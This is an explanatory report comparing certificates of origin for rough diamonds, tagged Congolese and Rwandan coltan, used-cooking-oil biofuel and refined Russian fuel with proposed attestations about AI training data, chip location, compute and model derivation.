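# Certifying the Provenance of AI Training Data, Chips and Models: Lessons from Fuels, Minerals and Diamonds

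## What does a certificate of origin claim, and what would one claim about an AI model?

A certificate of origin is a statement of where a good came from, issued or endorsed by a government or a certification scheme. Exporters of rough diamonds have needed one since 2003, and private schemes issue similar certificates for biofuels and some metal ores. Governments and corporate buyers now ask for comparable statements about which data went into an AI model, where a company keeps its chips, and which older model a developer started from. Few of these statements have a standard form yet. Much of the older trades' two decades of experience with certificates has been discouraging.

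An attestation is a statement by an identified party that something is true, made for others to rely on. A certificate of origin is one kind of attestation. Provenance is a thing's documented origin and later handling. The chain of custody is the sequence of holders from source to buyer, plus the records that link them.

Origin has to be documented because a buyer cannot see it in the product. A rough diamond from a mine under rebel control looks like any other. The Kimberley Process, the intergovernmental scheme that requires a certificate for every international shipment of rough diamonds, says in *Find answers to the big challenges we face* that researchers have not agreed on how to tell where an individual stone comes from. The scheme therefore relies on administrative controls. Without such controls, an honest seller and a dishonest one can make the same claim about identical stones,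 and the honest one earns nothing extra for telling the truth unless someone the buyer trusts vouches for it. *The Concept of Mineral Certification*, from Germany's geological survey (BGR), describes certification as a voluntary bargain in which producers promise to meet a standard, consumers promise to prefer goods that meet it, and a credible third party guarantees compliance.

Certification requires five roles. The producer supplies the good and makes the first statement about it. The certifier issues the certificate, the auditor checks whether it is credible, and the buyer relies on it. The enforcer stops or punishes anyone who uses a false certificate to trade.

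### One shipment of rough diamonds

Rebel armies in Sierra Leone, Angola and Liberia paid for their wars partly with diamonds, and in 2000 the United Nations General Assembly called for a "simple and workable" certification scheme. Governments set up the Kimberley Process at Interlaken in November 2002. It now has 60 participants representing 86 countries, according to the Indian news agency IANS (*India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility*, 2026). Participants may trade rough diamonds only with one another, so a country outside the scheme loses most of its legal market.

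Diggers in Sierra Leone, the producers in this example, might sell a parcel of diamonds to a local dealer, who exports it to Antwerp. The *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), the scheme's own text as reproduced in British law, recommends that governments license every small-scale miner, record each one's name, address and permitted area, and make dealers keep daily records of purchases and sales for five years. The main undertaking is looser, and is that each country should run "a system of internal controls" designed to keep conflict diamonds out of its trade. How much anyone knows about the parcel at its point of first entry, the place where a good first receives its label, therefore depends on the country.

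An office of the exporting government certifies the diamonds. The exporter brings them in, and the office may ask for a declaration that they are not conflict diamonds. The office then validates a numbered, forgery-resistant certificate, seals it with the stones in a tamper-proof container, and e-mails the importing country the weight, value, origin and serial number.

The European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), which reprints the scheme's rules, requires the certificate to state that the diamonds "have been handled in accordance with the provisions" of the scheme. The certificate must also give the exporter and importer, the weight in carats, the value in dollars, the number of parcels, the dates of issue and expiry and, where all the stones come from one country, the name of that country. The rules do not require the name of a mine. They define conflict diamonds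 as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance conflict aimed at undermining legitimate governments. Violence by a government's own soldiers falls outside this definition, so a certificate does not prove that a diamond is blameless. The industry's World Diamond Council has pressed for a broader definition, but the annual meeting in New Delhi closed in December 2026 without agreement, according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*.

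At Antwerp, the Belgian authorities may admit the parcel only if it comes with a validated certificate that clearly identifies the consignment and its seals are unbroken. Officials can open every container or use a risk analysis to choose which ones to open. If everything is in order, they confirm the certificate within ten working days; otherwise they detain the shipment. The importing country also sends confirmation of receipt to the exporting country, so both have a record of the parcel. Each EU member state sets its own penalties, which must be able to strip offenders of any profit. The UK government's *Conflict Diamonds and the Kimberley Process* similarly warns importers that stones without intact seals and a valid certificate are liable to seizure.

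The documentation gets weaker after the stones reach the Antwerp dealer, who is the first buyer. The authority keeps the original certificate. When the dealer sells the stones within Europe, the next buyer gets an invoice with a warranty that they are conflict-free, which may rest only on a similar warranty from the dealer's own supplier. If the dealer exports the stones again, officials want conclusive evidence that they entered Europe lawfully, but officials may accept a signed declaration to that effect from a member of an approved trade body. A polished stone needs no Kimberley certificate. The person who buys the ring relies on the word of a jeweller, whom the scheme does not certify.

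The auditor is the hardest of the five to find. European rules require traders in the approved bodies to have an independent auditor certify that their invoices are complete and show no forbidden purchase, but this only checks documents against other documents. Governments also review one another, but a review visit needs the consent of the country under review, and the report goes on a restricted part of the scheme's website. The scheme's monitoring group finalised six such reports in 2026, according to IANS. In *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer*, the Belgian research institute IPIS and several civil-society groups argue that governments have a strong interest in defending their own certificates, and that the scheme obliges no company to undergo an independent audit. The European audit rule answers them only partly, because it binds only traders who join an approved body. Under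 BGR's definition, the auditor should be a disinterested third party, but the scheme gives that role to the exporting state.

### Tagged ore and waste oil

The ores of tin, tantalum and tungsten, or 3T minerals, raise the same worry about armed groups, and an industry programme called ITSCI supplies labels for them. ITSCI's *Providing Support for Due Diligence to Enable Responsible Trade* explains that field staff first visit a mine to check its expected output and security. If they approve it, ITSCI issues numbered tags to government agents, who attach one to each bag of ore and record its details. Agents record similar data when the bag reaches the processor and the exporter, and a data centre compares the entries for errors and anomalies. Mining Weekly's *Congo mine deploys digital weapons in fight against conflict minerals* describes similar tagging under a rival scheme at a pit near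 Rubaya, in eastern Congo, where government agents attach and scan the tags while the scheme's employees stand by. ITSCI says it monitors around 3,000 mines, supports exports of over 23,000 tonnes a year and records about 1,800 risks a year. It also audits its member companies. It does not publish the location or output of individual mines because, it says, competitors could use the information. AI developers give much the same reason for not disclosing their data sources.

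Public policy makes private certificates for waste-based biofuel valuable. Fuel made from used cooking oil counts towards European renewable-energy targets. It now makes up more than a third of Europe's biofuel consumption, according to *Used Cooking Oil*, a briefing from Transport & Environment, a campaign group that wants Europe to stop counting imported fuel of this kind. Used cooking oil and fresh palm oil are so alike chemically that inspectors mostly check documents instead of testing the fuel. The European Union endorses private schemes to oversee those checks, the largest of which is International Sustainability and Carbon Certification (ISCC). A restaurant signs a declaration that its oil is waste. A certified collector gathers oil from many restaurants and sells it to a fuel producer, and auditors examine the books. Under the mass balance rule, the quantities in the books must match,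 even if different oils have passed through the same tank. A restaurant is itself audited only if it supplies more than five tonnes a month, and almost none do.

### What goes into an AI model

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, consists mainly of a very large file of numbers called weights. To train the model, a program starts with random weights, uses them to predict the next word in a passage of text, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words, which developers collect from websites, books, licensed archives, their own users and, increasingly, the output of other models. The model still works if the developer deletes all the text after training. Nobody can read a list of sources from the weights, but models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text, which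 gives an investigator some evidence of where the text came from.

Many models are built from other models. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data. For example, a hospital group might train a model with published weights on medical notes. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many thousands of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The new model picks up some of the older model's abilities, even though the developer hasn't copied any of its weights.

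All this runs on specialised chips that do many multiplications in parallel. A developer links thousands of these chips in a data centre and runs them for weeks or months. Their work is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on real-valued numbers, and a large training run takes more than 10^24 FLOPs.

### The claims, and who wants them

A developer might attest that it trained a model on certain data. Authors, publishers and other rights holders want developers to make this claim because they can hardly negotiate a fee or sue without knowing whose work was used. The European Union already requires a public summary of training content.

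A developer might instead attest that it did not use certain data. Rights holders who refused permission want this assurance, as do patients whose records were on a server the developer could access. Safety regulators can use it too, because a model's test score means little if the test questions were in its training data. This is harder to show than that data was used, because it takes a complete record of the training data, whereas a single document can prove that a book was included. The diamond trade's "conflict-free" is also a negative claim.

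Export-control agencies decide which countries may buy advanced chips, and after the first sale they want to confirm that the chips are still in the same place with the same owner. Safety regulators want to know how much computation a developer used to train a model, because the amount roughly indicates what the model can do and provides a convenient threshold for legal duties. If governments ever agreed by treaty to limit the training of powerful models, each would need the same figure from the others. Each would also have a reason to understate its own figure, so the others would need some account of its chips to believe it.

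The remaining claim is that one model was derived from another, through fine-tuning or distillation. Here the rights holders are AI developers, many of whom forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs. A safety regulator would also want to know which model another was derived from, since a fault in the original may persist in the derived model.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of unsolved technical questions, covers most of this list under verification: training data, chip location, the workloads that chips run, and proof that a developer carried out the training it describes. Descent from another model has no entry of its own there. Reuel and colleagues call many of the tools they discuss hypothetical and point out that hardware built to monitor the largest developers could also be used to spy on ordinary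 users.

Chips are the most like diamonds because each is a physical object that can be in only one place at a time. Data and weights are files, which anyone can copy perfectly at almost no cost. This makes them harder to track. Governments in the Kimberley Process publish production and trade statistics partly to expose anomalies, such as a country exporting more carats than it mines, but copying a dataset creates no such discrepancy. Unlike with diamonds, the producer is also the certifier for most claims about a model, because no one but the developer is available to certify them.

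### Three questions about any attestation

Someone may forge a certificate or alter it on the way. The Kimberley Process has warned traders about fake certificates supposedly from the Democratic Republic of Congo, and it uses serial numbers, seals and e-mails between authorities to catch them. This problem is much easier to solve for digital files. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes, so a developer who publishes a dataset's hash cannot later swap the dataset undetected.

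An unaltered record can still be false, so checking it also means asking whether the first entry was true. If someone puts a genuine tag on a bag of ore from the wrong mine, the bag will pass every later comparison, because each later entry copies the first. ITSCI acknowledges allegations that people in North Kivu, a province of eastern Congo, have misused and sold its tags. A collector's form signed by a restaurant could also be false from the start. Hashing doesn't solve this problem, because a developer who leaves pirated books off the list can compute a valid hash of the shortened list.

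Another question is whether anyone acts when the record is false. A customs officer can detain a parcel, and a court can fine the importer. The remedy is weaker when a government certifies carelessly, because the participants in the Kimberley Process decide by consensus and that government is one of them. An AI developer that misstated its training data would have little to fear unless a regulator, court or customer could find out and had a reason to care.

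## What happens to a claim of origin when goods are mixed?

A sealed parcel of diamonds or a tagged bag of ore keeps its label as long as nobody opens it, but most commodities are mixed on the way to the buyer. Collectors pour waste oil from hundreds of restaurants into one tanker, and refineries run crude from several countries through the same pipes. No particular litre can then be labelled with its origin, so the trade needs a rule for how much of the mixture may carry the label.

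Four rules, called chain-of-custody models, are in common use. The table applies them to a plant that buys 40 tonnes of certified waste oil and 60 tonnes of other oil in a month, assuming the plant loses nothing in processing.

| Model | What the plant does with the oil | What it may tell a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | Keeps each certified lot apart from all other oil, including other certified lots | "This oil came from this collector" |
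| Segregation | Pools certified lots in one tank and keeps other oil out | "All of this oil is certified waste oil" |
| Mass balance | May put all 100 tonnes in one tank, and sells any 40 as certified | "We bought as much certified oil as we sold" |
| Book and claim | Sells all 100 tonnes as ordinary oil, while certificates for 40 tonnes go to a separate buyer | To the certificate buyer only: "You paid for 40 tonnes of certified oil somewhere" |

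ISEAL's *Chain of custody models and definitions* (2016), a reference document from the association of sustainability standards, lists the models in this order because the link between the goods and the claim weakens at each step. Goods can move down the list on their way to the consumer but never up, since nobody can reconnect a claim to goods that have lost it. ISEAL doubts that book and claim is a chain-of-custody model. The international standards body ISO accepts it, and ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026) has five models because it also counts controlled blending, in which the plant mixes the oils and declares the true proportion, here 40 per cent. The 2016 ISEAL document treats controlled blending as the strictest kind of mass balance.

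The looser kinds of mass balance let a company balance its accounts over several months or across several sites. One of ISEAL's examples is a factory that balances its accounts every four months. It labels half its goods each month as coming from certified farms, although the certified share of its ingredients is 75 per cent in the second month and 25 per cent in the third. Another is a company with three factories that prints "33% of our product is sourced from certified farms" on everything it makes, including goods from a factory that never receives any certified ingredients. The rules allow both practices, but ISEAL notes that auditing gets harder as the accounts expand from a batch to a site and then to a group of sites.

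### Why trades choose the looser rules

Segregation requires a second tank, a second set of pipes, cleaning between loads and trucks that leave half full. Those costs barely shrink when the certified volume is small, so if only a few per cent of goods are certified, the premium would have to be very large to cover them. Mass balance needs a ledger instead of separate equipment, and ISO recommends it where the stricter models are not feasible. Segregating electricity would require a second grid, and ISO's companion standard on book and claim lists electricity grids and shared gas pipelines as typical uses of that model.

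There is also a decent argument of principle for the looser rules. If the purpose is to pay people to collect waste oil, it doesn't matter which engine burns the oil, because the collector receives the same money and the effect on the climate is the same. The argument fails when the buyer wants to exclude goods from a particular source. A buyer who wants a "conflict-free" diamond would not accept one mined by a rebel army just because the dealer had bought an equal weight of clean stones.

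Most claims about AI training data are likewise claims that certain material was excluded. A developer that trained a model on 40 per cent licensed text cannot sell 40 per cent of the model's answers as licensed, because all of the text adjusted the same weights. It could declare the percentage, as in controlled blending, but an author who refused permission could not learn from that figure whether her book was in the other 60 per cent.

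### One false declaration

Suppose the supplier of 10 of the plant's 60 uncertified tonnes signs a form stating that its fresh palm oil is waste. The plant's books now show 50 tonnes of certified oil coming in, and the plant sells 50 tonnes as certified and 50 as ordinary. Purchases equal sales, both for certified oil and in total, so an auditor who adds up every entry correctly will find nothing wrong.

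Mass balance accounting would reveal cheating if the plant tried to sell 50 certified tonnes against 40 tonnes of declarations. But it does not include a check on whether the declarations are true, so the plant can sell as many certified tonnes on a false declaration as on a true one.

Mass balance also makes testing the product pointless, because the tank contains the same 100 tonnes whether or not the supplier lied. Under segregation, the false 10 tonnes would have made up a fifth of the certified tank, and a laboratory could at least have looked for them. Under mass balance, a buyer who finds that a certified delivery is 60 per cent fresh palm oil learns nothing, because an honest plant could have delivered the same mix. The remaining evidence is at the supplier's premises.

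### What a laboratory can tell about cooking oil

Frying leaves chemical traces in oil. Heat and air join some fat molecules into larger ones and oxidise others, and water from the food splits some of them into free fatty acids. Khor (2019), a thesis on recycled palm oil, examined polymerised fats, oxidised fats and a short fatty acid called caprylic acid as proposed markers of used oil. It tracked how these compounds form during heating and frying, and looked for them in commercial cooking oils and recycled samples. *Detection of fresh palm oil adulteration with recycled cooking oil* (2018) tested whether fatty acids and infrared spectra could reveal laboratory-made recycled oil mixed into fresh palm olein, the liquid part of palm oil, at concentrations of 1 to 50 per cent.

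Both projects were looking for used oil in fresh oil, which is a food-safety problem. Biofuel buyers worry about the reverse, fresh oil sold as waste oil, which is harder to test for. A laboratory can catch the crudest version, because a tanker of supposed waste oil with no sign of frying would be suspicious. But real waste oil varies with what each restaurant fried, in which oil and for how long, so no single level of a marker separates the genuine from the false. A cheat can dilute real waste oil with fresh oil, and can also heat the fresh oil to produce the markers.

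Processing then removes most of the evidence of the oil's origin. Makers of renewable diesel treat the oil with hydrogen, which turns fats into hydrocarbons much like those in ordinary diesel. Radiocarbon measurement can still show whether the carbon came from recent plants or from petroleum, but not whether the oil had been used for cooking.

Even for edible oils, where the tests have had more attention, the *Review of current and emerging analytical methods* from Britain's Food Standards Agency describes methods "in their relative infancy". Developers had often not tried them on oils from a wide range of suppliers and seasons, or in collaborative trials, where several laboratories analyse the same samples. The review also criticises their accuracy. For now, it is sensible to use a chemical test to decide which collector to visit, but the result is weak grounds for cancelling a certificate.

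### Diamonds of mixed origin

Diamond trading houses sort rough stones from many mines into matching parcels because a polisher wants many stones of similar size, shape, colour and clarity, and one mine rarely supplies enough of them at a time. Stones from Botswana, Angola and Canada may end up in the same parcel. The Kimberley certificate then cannot list a single country of origin, and the parcel leaves the trading centre as "mixed origin".

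This is segregation in the table's terms. Every stone in the box should have arrived under a valid certificate, so the claim "not a conflict diamond" can still be made after sorting, even though each stone's country of origin is lost. That is reasonable if all the participating governments' certificates deserve equal trust. If one government certifies carelessly, its stones are trusted as much as the others in the box, and a later buyer cannot tell them apart.

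A buyer with a stricter standard than the scheme's also cannot tell whether mixed goods meet it. The European Union and other G7 members faced this problem when they banned Russian diamonds in 2024, including those cut in other countries. Russian diamonds fund a government rather than a rebel army, so they travel with valid Kimberley certificates. If a certificate reads "mixed origin", a customs officer cannot tell from it whether the parcel contains Russian stones.

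### Crude oil and the European ban

Oil refiners also blend on purpose, because each refinery runs best on crude of a certain density and sulphur content. For three years after the European Union stopped buying most Russian crude, it kept importing diesel and jet fuel that refineries elsewhere had made from Russian crude. The International Energy Agency estimated that the EU and Britain together imported about 290,000 barrels a day of this fuel in 2025, according to OPIS's *EU Ban on Fuel Made From Russian Crude Kicks in*. India refined 80 per cent of it and Turkey 15 per cent.

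On 21 January 2026 the EU banned imports of products refined from Russian crude oil. *Import Ban on Refined Products Obtained from Russian Crude Oil* (2026), the European Commission's guidance to importers, requires them to identify the country where the crude was extracted. It also advises them to include a guarantee of non-Russian origin in the purchase contract, so that the supplier is liable if the guarantee is false. The guidance accepts that nobody can certify the origin of every molecule once crudes share a tank, so it focuses on the refinery.

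A refinery with separate processing lines may sell to Europe if it can prove that the cargo came from a line using no Russian crude. A refinery that cannot separate its crudes may sell there only if it can show that it neither received nor processed Russian crude for the production line during the 60 days before the date on the bill of lading, the receipt a carrier gives when a ship loads. Residue that pumps cannot remove from the bottom of a tank does not count against the refinery.

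In June 2026 the Commission added an arithmetical check for refineries with separate lines. In its example, one line can process 400,000 barrels a day for domestic and other non-European customers, and another can process 800,000 barrels a day for Europe. Over 60 days the first line can process at most 24 million barrels. If 27 million barrels of Russian crude arrive in that time, the Commission presumes that the excess 3 million went through the European line. The refinery then loses access until a 60-day period passes in which no more than 24 million barrels of Russian crude arrive.

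The check can expose a false claim, but it cannot prove that a refinery kept Russian crude on the right line. A refinery that received 20 million barrels of Russian crude would pass even if it had sent 5 million of them through the wrong line. The Commission therefore also wants an independent surveyor to confirm that the pipes and valves isolate the two lines and that the control software cannot route oil between them. The surveyor's report must be no more than 30 days old when the ship loads. For each cargo, a named person at the refinery signs an attestation stating how many barrels of Russian and other crude the refinery received and which line processed the Russian crude.

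The Commission does not accept mass balance. A refinery may not mix its crudes and then assign the Russian barrels to domestic customers on paper. The Commission's stated reason is that the ban is meant to cut Russia's oil revenue, which European purchases from such a refinery would still support. This is not entirely convincing, because a refinery with two separate lines can also keep buying Russian crude, up to the full capacity of one line. A better reason is that a surveyor can inspect the valves on separate lines, whereas a paper allocation rests only on the refinery's word.

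The exemptions are wide. Importers need no evidence about the crude used in products from eight partner countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia. Countries that export more crude than they import are presumed to refine their own, and S&P Global (2025) counted 81 of them. Customs officers may set this presumption aside if, for example, a country starts importing a disproportionate amount of Russian crude. For many small countries, the Commission had only regional trade figures and gave each one its region's status, which is how Bhutan was listed as a net oil exporter. Inside the EU, Hungary and Slovakia still receive Russian crude by pipeline under a 2022 exemption, and their imports have risen, according to Sedlák (2026) in *Europe's Sanctions on Russia*.

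### How the ban has worked in 2026

*Assessing the Closure of the EU's Refining Loophole* (Katinas, Hilgenstock and Risinger, 2026), published by the Ukrainian research centre KSE Institute, is the most careful assessment so far. It tracks 11 refineries in India, Turkey, Brunei and Georgia that had processed Russian crude and sold fuel to countries that sanction Russia. EU imports of Russian-derived fuel from these refineries fell by 69 per cent between the second half of 2025 and February–April 2026, to about 55,000 barrels a day.

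Around 50,000 of those remaining barrels came from three refineries that do not have separate lines. Kulevi in Georgia bought all its crude from Russia, and Tüpraş İzmit in Turkey increased its use of Russian crude after the ban began. It is hard to see how the paperwork for Kulevi's fuel could have been honest, but Katinas and colleagues only call the volumes potentially problematic and ask for more investigation.

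They are cautious partly because their method assumes perfect mixing, so if a refinery takes 40 per cent of its crude from Russia, they count every product as 40 per cent Russian. This is a fair way to estimate a total, but it cannot prove that a particular cargo was made from Russian crude. They also warn that American sanctions on Russian oil producers took effect at about the same time, so Europe was not responsible for all of the 28 per cent fall in the refineries' overall use of Russian crude.

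Later figures are less encouraging. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) counts cargoes that arrive at EU ports from refineries processing Russian crude. Its *February 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026) found 17 such cargoes between the start of the ban and the end of February. The August 2026 edition found 20 in that month alone. The count fell to 7 in September and rose to 12 in October, according to *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026).

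These cargoes are not proven breaches. The New Indian Express' *Indian refiners' fuel exports to the West jump 43 per cent* (2026) reported that six of the seven September cargoes came from Jamnagar in India, the world's largest refinery. Russian crude made up 32 per cent of Jamnagar's imports that summer, but the refinery has separate lines and may have followed the rules. An outsider cannot tell whether it did, because the surveyors' reports and attestations go to the importer and, on request, to customs.

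Euronews' *Russian oil reached EU after ban, earning €500mn* (2026) estimates that Russia earned €500 million from fuel that reached the EU despite the ban, mostly through India and Turkey. That is less than Russia earned from fossil fuel exports in a single day in October, which Wickenden puts at €754 million. The ban has considerably reduced the Russian share of European fuel, but Russia has found other customers.

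### The last place to check

The ban concentrates on refineries because they are a control point, a stage with so few firms that checking them covers most of the trade. In Turkey, three refineries took between 97 and 100 per cent of the crude that arrived by sea during the period Katinas and colleagues studied. Nobody could inspect the thousands of wells that supply such refineries or the millions of drivers who buy from them. Tantalum ore also comes from thousands of small pits, while a few dozen smelters and processors handle most of the world's supply.

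Physical evidence of origin also ends at the refinery or smelter. Before smelting, the tags on bags of ore and the chemistry of the grains can help identify the mine. Smelting removes the impurities that would have distinguished one mine's ore from another's, leaving only metal and the smelter's own record of what went in. Cutting likewise removes evidence of origin along with much of a diamond's surface, and the Kimberley paper trail ends there too. Distilling one AI model from another can similarly remove traces of origin.

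Diamond cutting is a less convenient control point than smelting. Most of the world's diamonds pass through the Indian city of Surat, but they are spread across thousands of workshops there. The trading houses that supply these workshops with rough diamonds are fewer and easier to inspect, but by that stage the stones can usually no longer be traced to their country of origin.

Isaac Levi, an analyst at CREA, proposed a blunter rule: a ban on imports from any refinery or storage terminal that had received Russian oil in the previous six months, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite 2025 drop, Russian oil exports still exceed pre-war levels, report shows* (2026). Customs would no longer need to know which line had made the diesel, only whether a Russian cargo had arrived, which ship-tracking firms can often establish without the refinery's help. But Europe would lose Jamnagar's fuel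 entirely unless the refinery stopped using Russian crude, and governments worried about diesel supplies have been reluctant to go that far.

A control point can only check what reaches it. If smugglers have already mixed Congolese coltan with Rwandan ore and obtained Rwandan tags, the smelter receives consistent documents. The smelter also may not look closely if the ore is cheap.

### Can ore or diamonds reveal where they came from?

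Geochemical fingerprinting is supposed to help with this problem. German geologists at BGR developed a version for coltan. Technicians take grains from a bag, identify the minerals under an electron microscope, and vaporise tiny spots with a laser to measure the trace elements. They work out the age of the grains from the uranium and lead in them. An analyst compares the results with reference samples from known mines and judges whether the bag could have come from the mine on its tag.

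The method works best when the true and claimed sources differ geologically, such as when one deposit is a billion years older than the other. Coltan from Rwanda and eastern Congo is harder to tell apart because the political border that matters to buyers runs through a shared belt of rock, where much of the coltan formed at around the same time. A mixed bag is harder still, because the analyst has to recognise a few foreign grains among many genuine ones.

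Diamonds offer much less to measure because they are almost pure carbon, with trace elements in minute amounts that can vary within one mine and even within one stone. Researchers have tried lasers and mass spectrometers on collections of stones from known mines, but have not yet agreed on a method. Success on such a collection would not prove a method reliable, because a statistical program that must choose among ten mines will assign even a stone from an eleventh to one of the ten.

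The accuracy a test needs depends on how common fraud is. Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of falsely labelled bags and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of honest ones, and that 50 bags in 1,000 are false. It will flag 45 false bags and 95 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged bags will be honest. An inspector could use such a test to choose which mine to visit, but a customs office could not fairly seize ore based on the result. Smelters could make the test more useful by keeping a small sealed sample of every lot, so that an investigator with other grounds for suspicion could still test the ore after the rest had been melted.

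## How have certified fuels and minerals been falsified?

Miners around Rubaya, in North Kivu, dig the coltan that yields about 15 per cent of the world's tantalum. ITSCI stopped tagging bags there in December 2023, after a year of incursions by armed groups, so any ITSCI tag on coltan mined there since then is false. By the end of April 2024 the rebel movement M23 had captured the mines. UN experts say that Rwandan troops fight alongside M23, which Rwanda denies.

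*Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), a report by the campaign group Global Witness, found that most of the coltan from M23-held Rubaya went to Rwanda and much of it was tagged there. UN experts who monitor sanctions on Congo estimated that smugglers took more than 120 tonnes a month across the border between May and October 2024. Global Witness puts the total for M23's first year at Rubaya at 1,400 tonnes or more. That ore would be worth about $60 million at $44 a kilo, roughly the value of one Rwandan exporter's coltan in 2024. The UN experts also reported a surge after M23 took the border city of Goma, with 195 tonnes of 3T minerals crossing from there in the last week of March 2025 alone, according to Swissinfo's *UN experts warn Congo's conflict minerals slipping into global market*.

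M23 keeps its own chain of custody. Traders pay the rebels $4 a kilo and the Rwandan government $3, and must show the tax receipt at roadblocks and at the border. The UN experts estimated that M23 earned $800,000 a month from coltan.

### How Congolese ore gets a Rwandan tag

Officials of Rwanda's mining board are supposed to attach the tags, which link each bag to a Rwandan mine. Four traders told Global Witness that ITSCI members buy their Rubaya coltan and that it ends up tagged. One said that the exporting company puts the tags on in Kigali, the Rwandan capital, "and thus it becomes Rwandan coltan". Another said he telephones the mining authorities, who bring as many tags as he needs. A third collects his at Kibumba, on the Congolese side of the border, so the ore is tagged as Rwandan before it leaves for Kigali. In at least two cases the buyers attached the tags themselves.

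Only the name of the mine is false, so ITSCI's later comparisons show no discrepancy. Mixing then removes the physical evidence of the ore's origin. According to Mining Weekly's *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at 'unprecedented levels', UN says* (2025), the UN experts' 2025 report described smugglers blending looted ore with local production, "effectively laundering" it as Rwandan.

In 2022, before M23 captured Rubaya, Global Witness reported that major Rwandan exporters had used ITSCI to launder large volumes of Congolese ore since the programme started in 2010. ITSCI denied it.

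Seven companies exported almost 85 per cent of Rwanda's coltan between January 2023 and September 2025. Global Witness says it has direct evidence that at least five of them bought from Rubaya. The evidence against Kanzamin, one of the five, comes from four traders who say they sold it Rubaya coltan and an employee who confirmed the purchases. The employee also said that Kanzamin had set up a small laboratory in Rubaya to measure the ore's tantalum content. Kanzamin did not reply to the allegations. Halcyon, a trading company in the United Arab Emirates that bought from Kanzamin, denied that the coltan came from Rubaya and said Global Witness had supplied no evidence about any particular transaction.

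The objection is partly fair, because the traders are anonymous, and someone who says he sold smuggled ore to a company has not shown which of its shipments contained it. But a Global Witness researcher also gathered evidence by posing as a trader from Rubaya and approaching two exporters, Sunrise Metal Company and Rani Mining. Both offered to buy the coltan and help get it over the border.

### Boss Mining Solution

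The UN experts' 2025 report also named a buyer, Boss Mining Solution, the first they had named since M23 took Rubaya. Levinson, Lewis and colleagues (2025), in *Major Rwandan coltan exporter bought smuggled Congolese minerals, UN report says*, examined the company using customs and corporate records. Boss Mining Solution exported at least 150 tonnes of coltan in 2024, worth $6.6 million, making it Rwanda's sixth-largest coltan exporter.

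Boss Mining's managing director, Eddy Habimana, said that the company had "never been involved in purchasing coltan from Rubaya" and that everything it bought complied with international guidelines. An employee said that it bought from other sellers and from a related company, Speck Minerals, whose two Rwandan mines together produced 18 tonnes a month. That would be 216 tonnes a year, more than enough to cover the exports. However, a 2018 audit by a Thai smelter put one mine's output at 2.3 tonnes a month. For the employee's figure to be right, the other mine would have to be very productive, or both would have to have grown a great deal since the audit. Levinson and colleagues could not verify what either mine produces now.

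Novacore, the trading company that buys Boss Mining's coltan, told Global Witness that it had visited Kigali and "found no anomalies" in the export volumes. Novacore's managing director co-owns Boss Mining. ITSCI has published incident reports about Boss Mining but has not suspended it.

### ITSCI's answer, and its figures

ITSCI replies that its critics treat all of Rwanda's mineral trade as if it carried ITSCI tags. The UN experts' latest report, published in June 2026, recorded a 58 per cent rise in Rwanda's tin ore exports in 2025, from 4,859 to 7,700 tonnes. In ITSCI's own records, tin ore exports fell by 6 per cent that year, to 3,326 tonnes. Across all 3T minerals, its tags covered only about half of Rwanda's official exports. In its July response to the report, ITSCI agrees that smuggling into Rwanda appears to have grown in 2025, but says the growth must have gone through supply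 chains it does not monitor.

This is persuasive for tin, but coltan needs a closer look, and ITSCI's two statements contain enough figures for one. Several of the totals below are approximate because ITSCI gives them only as changes from the previous year.

| Coltan from Rwanda, in tonnes | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exports with ITSCI tags | 2,354 | about 2,040 |
| Official Rwandan exports | about 2,400 | about 2,600 |
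| Imports from Rwanda recorded by other countries | about 2,900 | about 3,300 |

In 2024, practically all the coltan that Rwanda officially exported carried an ITSCI tag, so any Rubaya ore that left through official channels that year would have carried one too. The tags could all be accurate only if Rwandan mines produced about 2,350 tonnes that year. Eleven mining experts and geologists told Levinson and colleagues that Rwanda exports far more than it produces, and one called the 2024 volume "totally implausible". In 2025 the tags still covered nearly four-fifths of official coltan exports, well above the one-half that ITSCI quotes for all three minerals combined.

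ITSCI also doubts the UN estimate of 120 tonnes a month. At that rate, smugglers would have brought in 960 tonnes between May and December 2024, but tagged coltan exports rose by only about 300 tonnes that year. Global Witness answers that smuggling was already heavy before M23 captured the mines, so some Rubaya ore could have replaced other smuggled ore under the same tags. It also suspects that some coltan left Rwanda without appearing in official exports, since other countries recorded about 500 tonnes more than Rwanda did in 2024. Both explanations are plausible, but ITSCI's argument does show that tagged exports cannot have absorbed all the extra ore if everything else stayed the same.

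The import figures may also be unreliable. In 2025 ITSCI reported that the world had imported 3,839 tonnes of Rwandan coltan in the first half of that year, and warned that the data were preliminary. Its 2026 statement implies only about 3,300 tonnes for all of 2025. A gap between two countries' customs records can result from smuggling, but also from warehousing, late reports or error.

Data on individual mines would be stronger evidence than national totals. ITSCI told Global Witness that it gets better results from checking whether a given mine could have produced a given lot. Global Witness asked for the mine-level records, but ITSCI refused, citing confidentiality.

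### What happened after the suspensions

In 2025 ITSCI reported 70 incidents involving implausible production or misuse of tags, and by July 2026 it had suspended six exporters. It also stopped giving tags to several mining companies that had begun using more than one tracing scheme, because a mine with two sets of tags can sell the same output twice on paper. ITSCI says these steps helped reduce its recorded exports.

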